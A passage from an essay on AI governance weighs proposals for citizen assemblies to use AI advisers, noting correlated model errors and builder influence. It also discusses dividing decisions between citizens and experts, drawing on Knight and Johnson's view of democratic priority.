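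Špecián also expects private consultations to make representatives more independent of one another, because they would not all depend on the same report or hearing. He argues that deliberation would catch many of the models' mistakes and that the remaining errors would tend to cancel out in the vote. But errors cancel out only if they differ, and Kohli found that different models often make the same ones.

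Špecián worries less about errors of fact than about what an AI adviser emphasises and leaves out, which its builders influence when they train it. They may train it to be both helpful and harmless, for instance, although these aims sometimes conflict. A representative judging how strict the rules should be might ask how an AI system could help someone make a dangerous virus. If her adviser refuses to answer, its builders have chosen caution over information on her behalf.

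He proposes that representatives consult several models, have them debate one another, and ask for dissenting opinions. A democratic body could also set the rules that the advisers follow. These safeguards would help most with one-sided answers, because a second model can supply an argument that the first omitted.

Špecián considers it an advantage that models have no careers or investments to protect. But the companies that build them do have investments to protect, and an assembly deciding how fast AI should develop would be taking advice from the products of companies it might restrict. Models would be safer as tutors that help members question human witnesses than as replacements for those witnesses. Špecián calls for experiments that compare human and machine advisers in simulated assemblies.

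### What becomes of the shared-goals argument

Anyone who divides decisions this way gives up step 3 of the shared-goals argument, and with it the claim that one inclusive procedure is best for every question. They claim only that citizens should choose the aims and acceptable risks, and that specialists should estimate the facts. This position is easier to defend, but it makes the result depend on how well the two groups work together.

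Longtermists and participatory movements can still cooperate. The release decision needs both a probability and a comparison of the possible losses, so better forecasts and a well-run assembly each make the other more useful. Longtermists could fund independent evaluators, and participatory movements could organise assemblies to set the thresholds. Neither group would have to believe that ordinary citizens are better than specialists at detecting deception in a model.

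Someone must also decide which questions count as technical, since a company could call its release threshold an engineering matter and an assembly could dismiss an inconvenient forecast as opinion. Jack Knight and James Johnson offer a principle for such disputes in *The Priority of Democracy*. According to *democratic legitimacy and democracys priority* (2013), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, they think democracy's main role is to let citizens choose and maintain the institutions that make other decisions, and that not every decision must be democratic.

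On this view, the public could delegate safety testing to experts, inspect the results and later take the power back. Participatory movements could accept expert decisions on these terms because the public would keep final authority. Longtermists would have to accept that the public might take the power back at the wrong moment.
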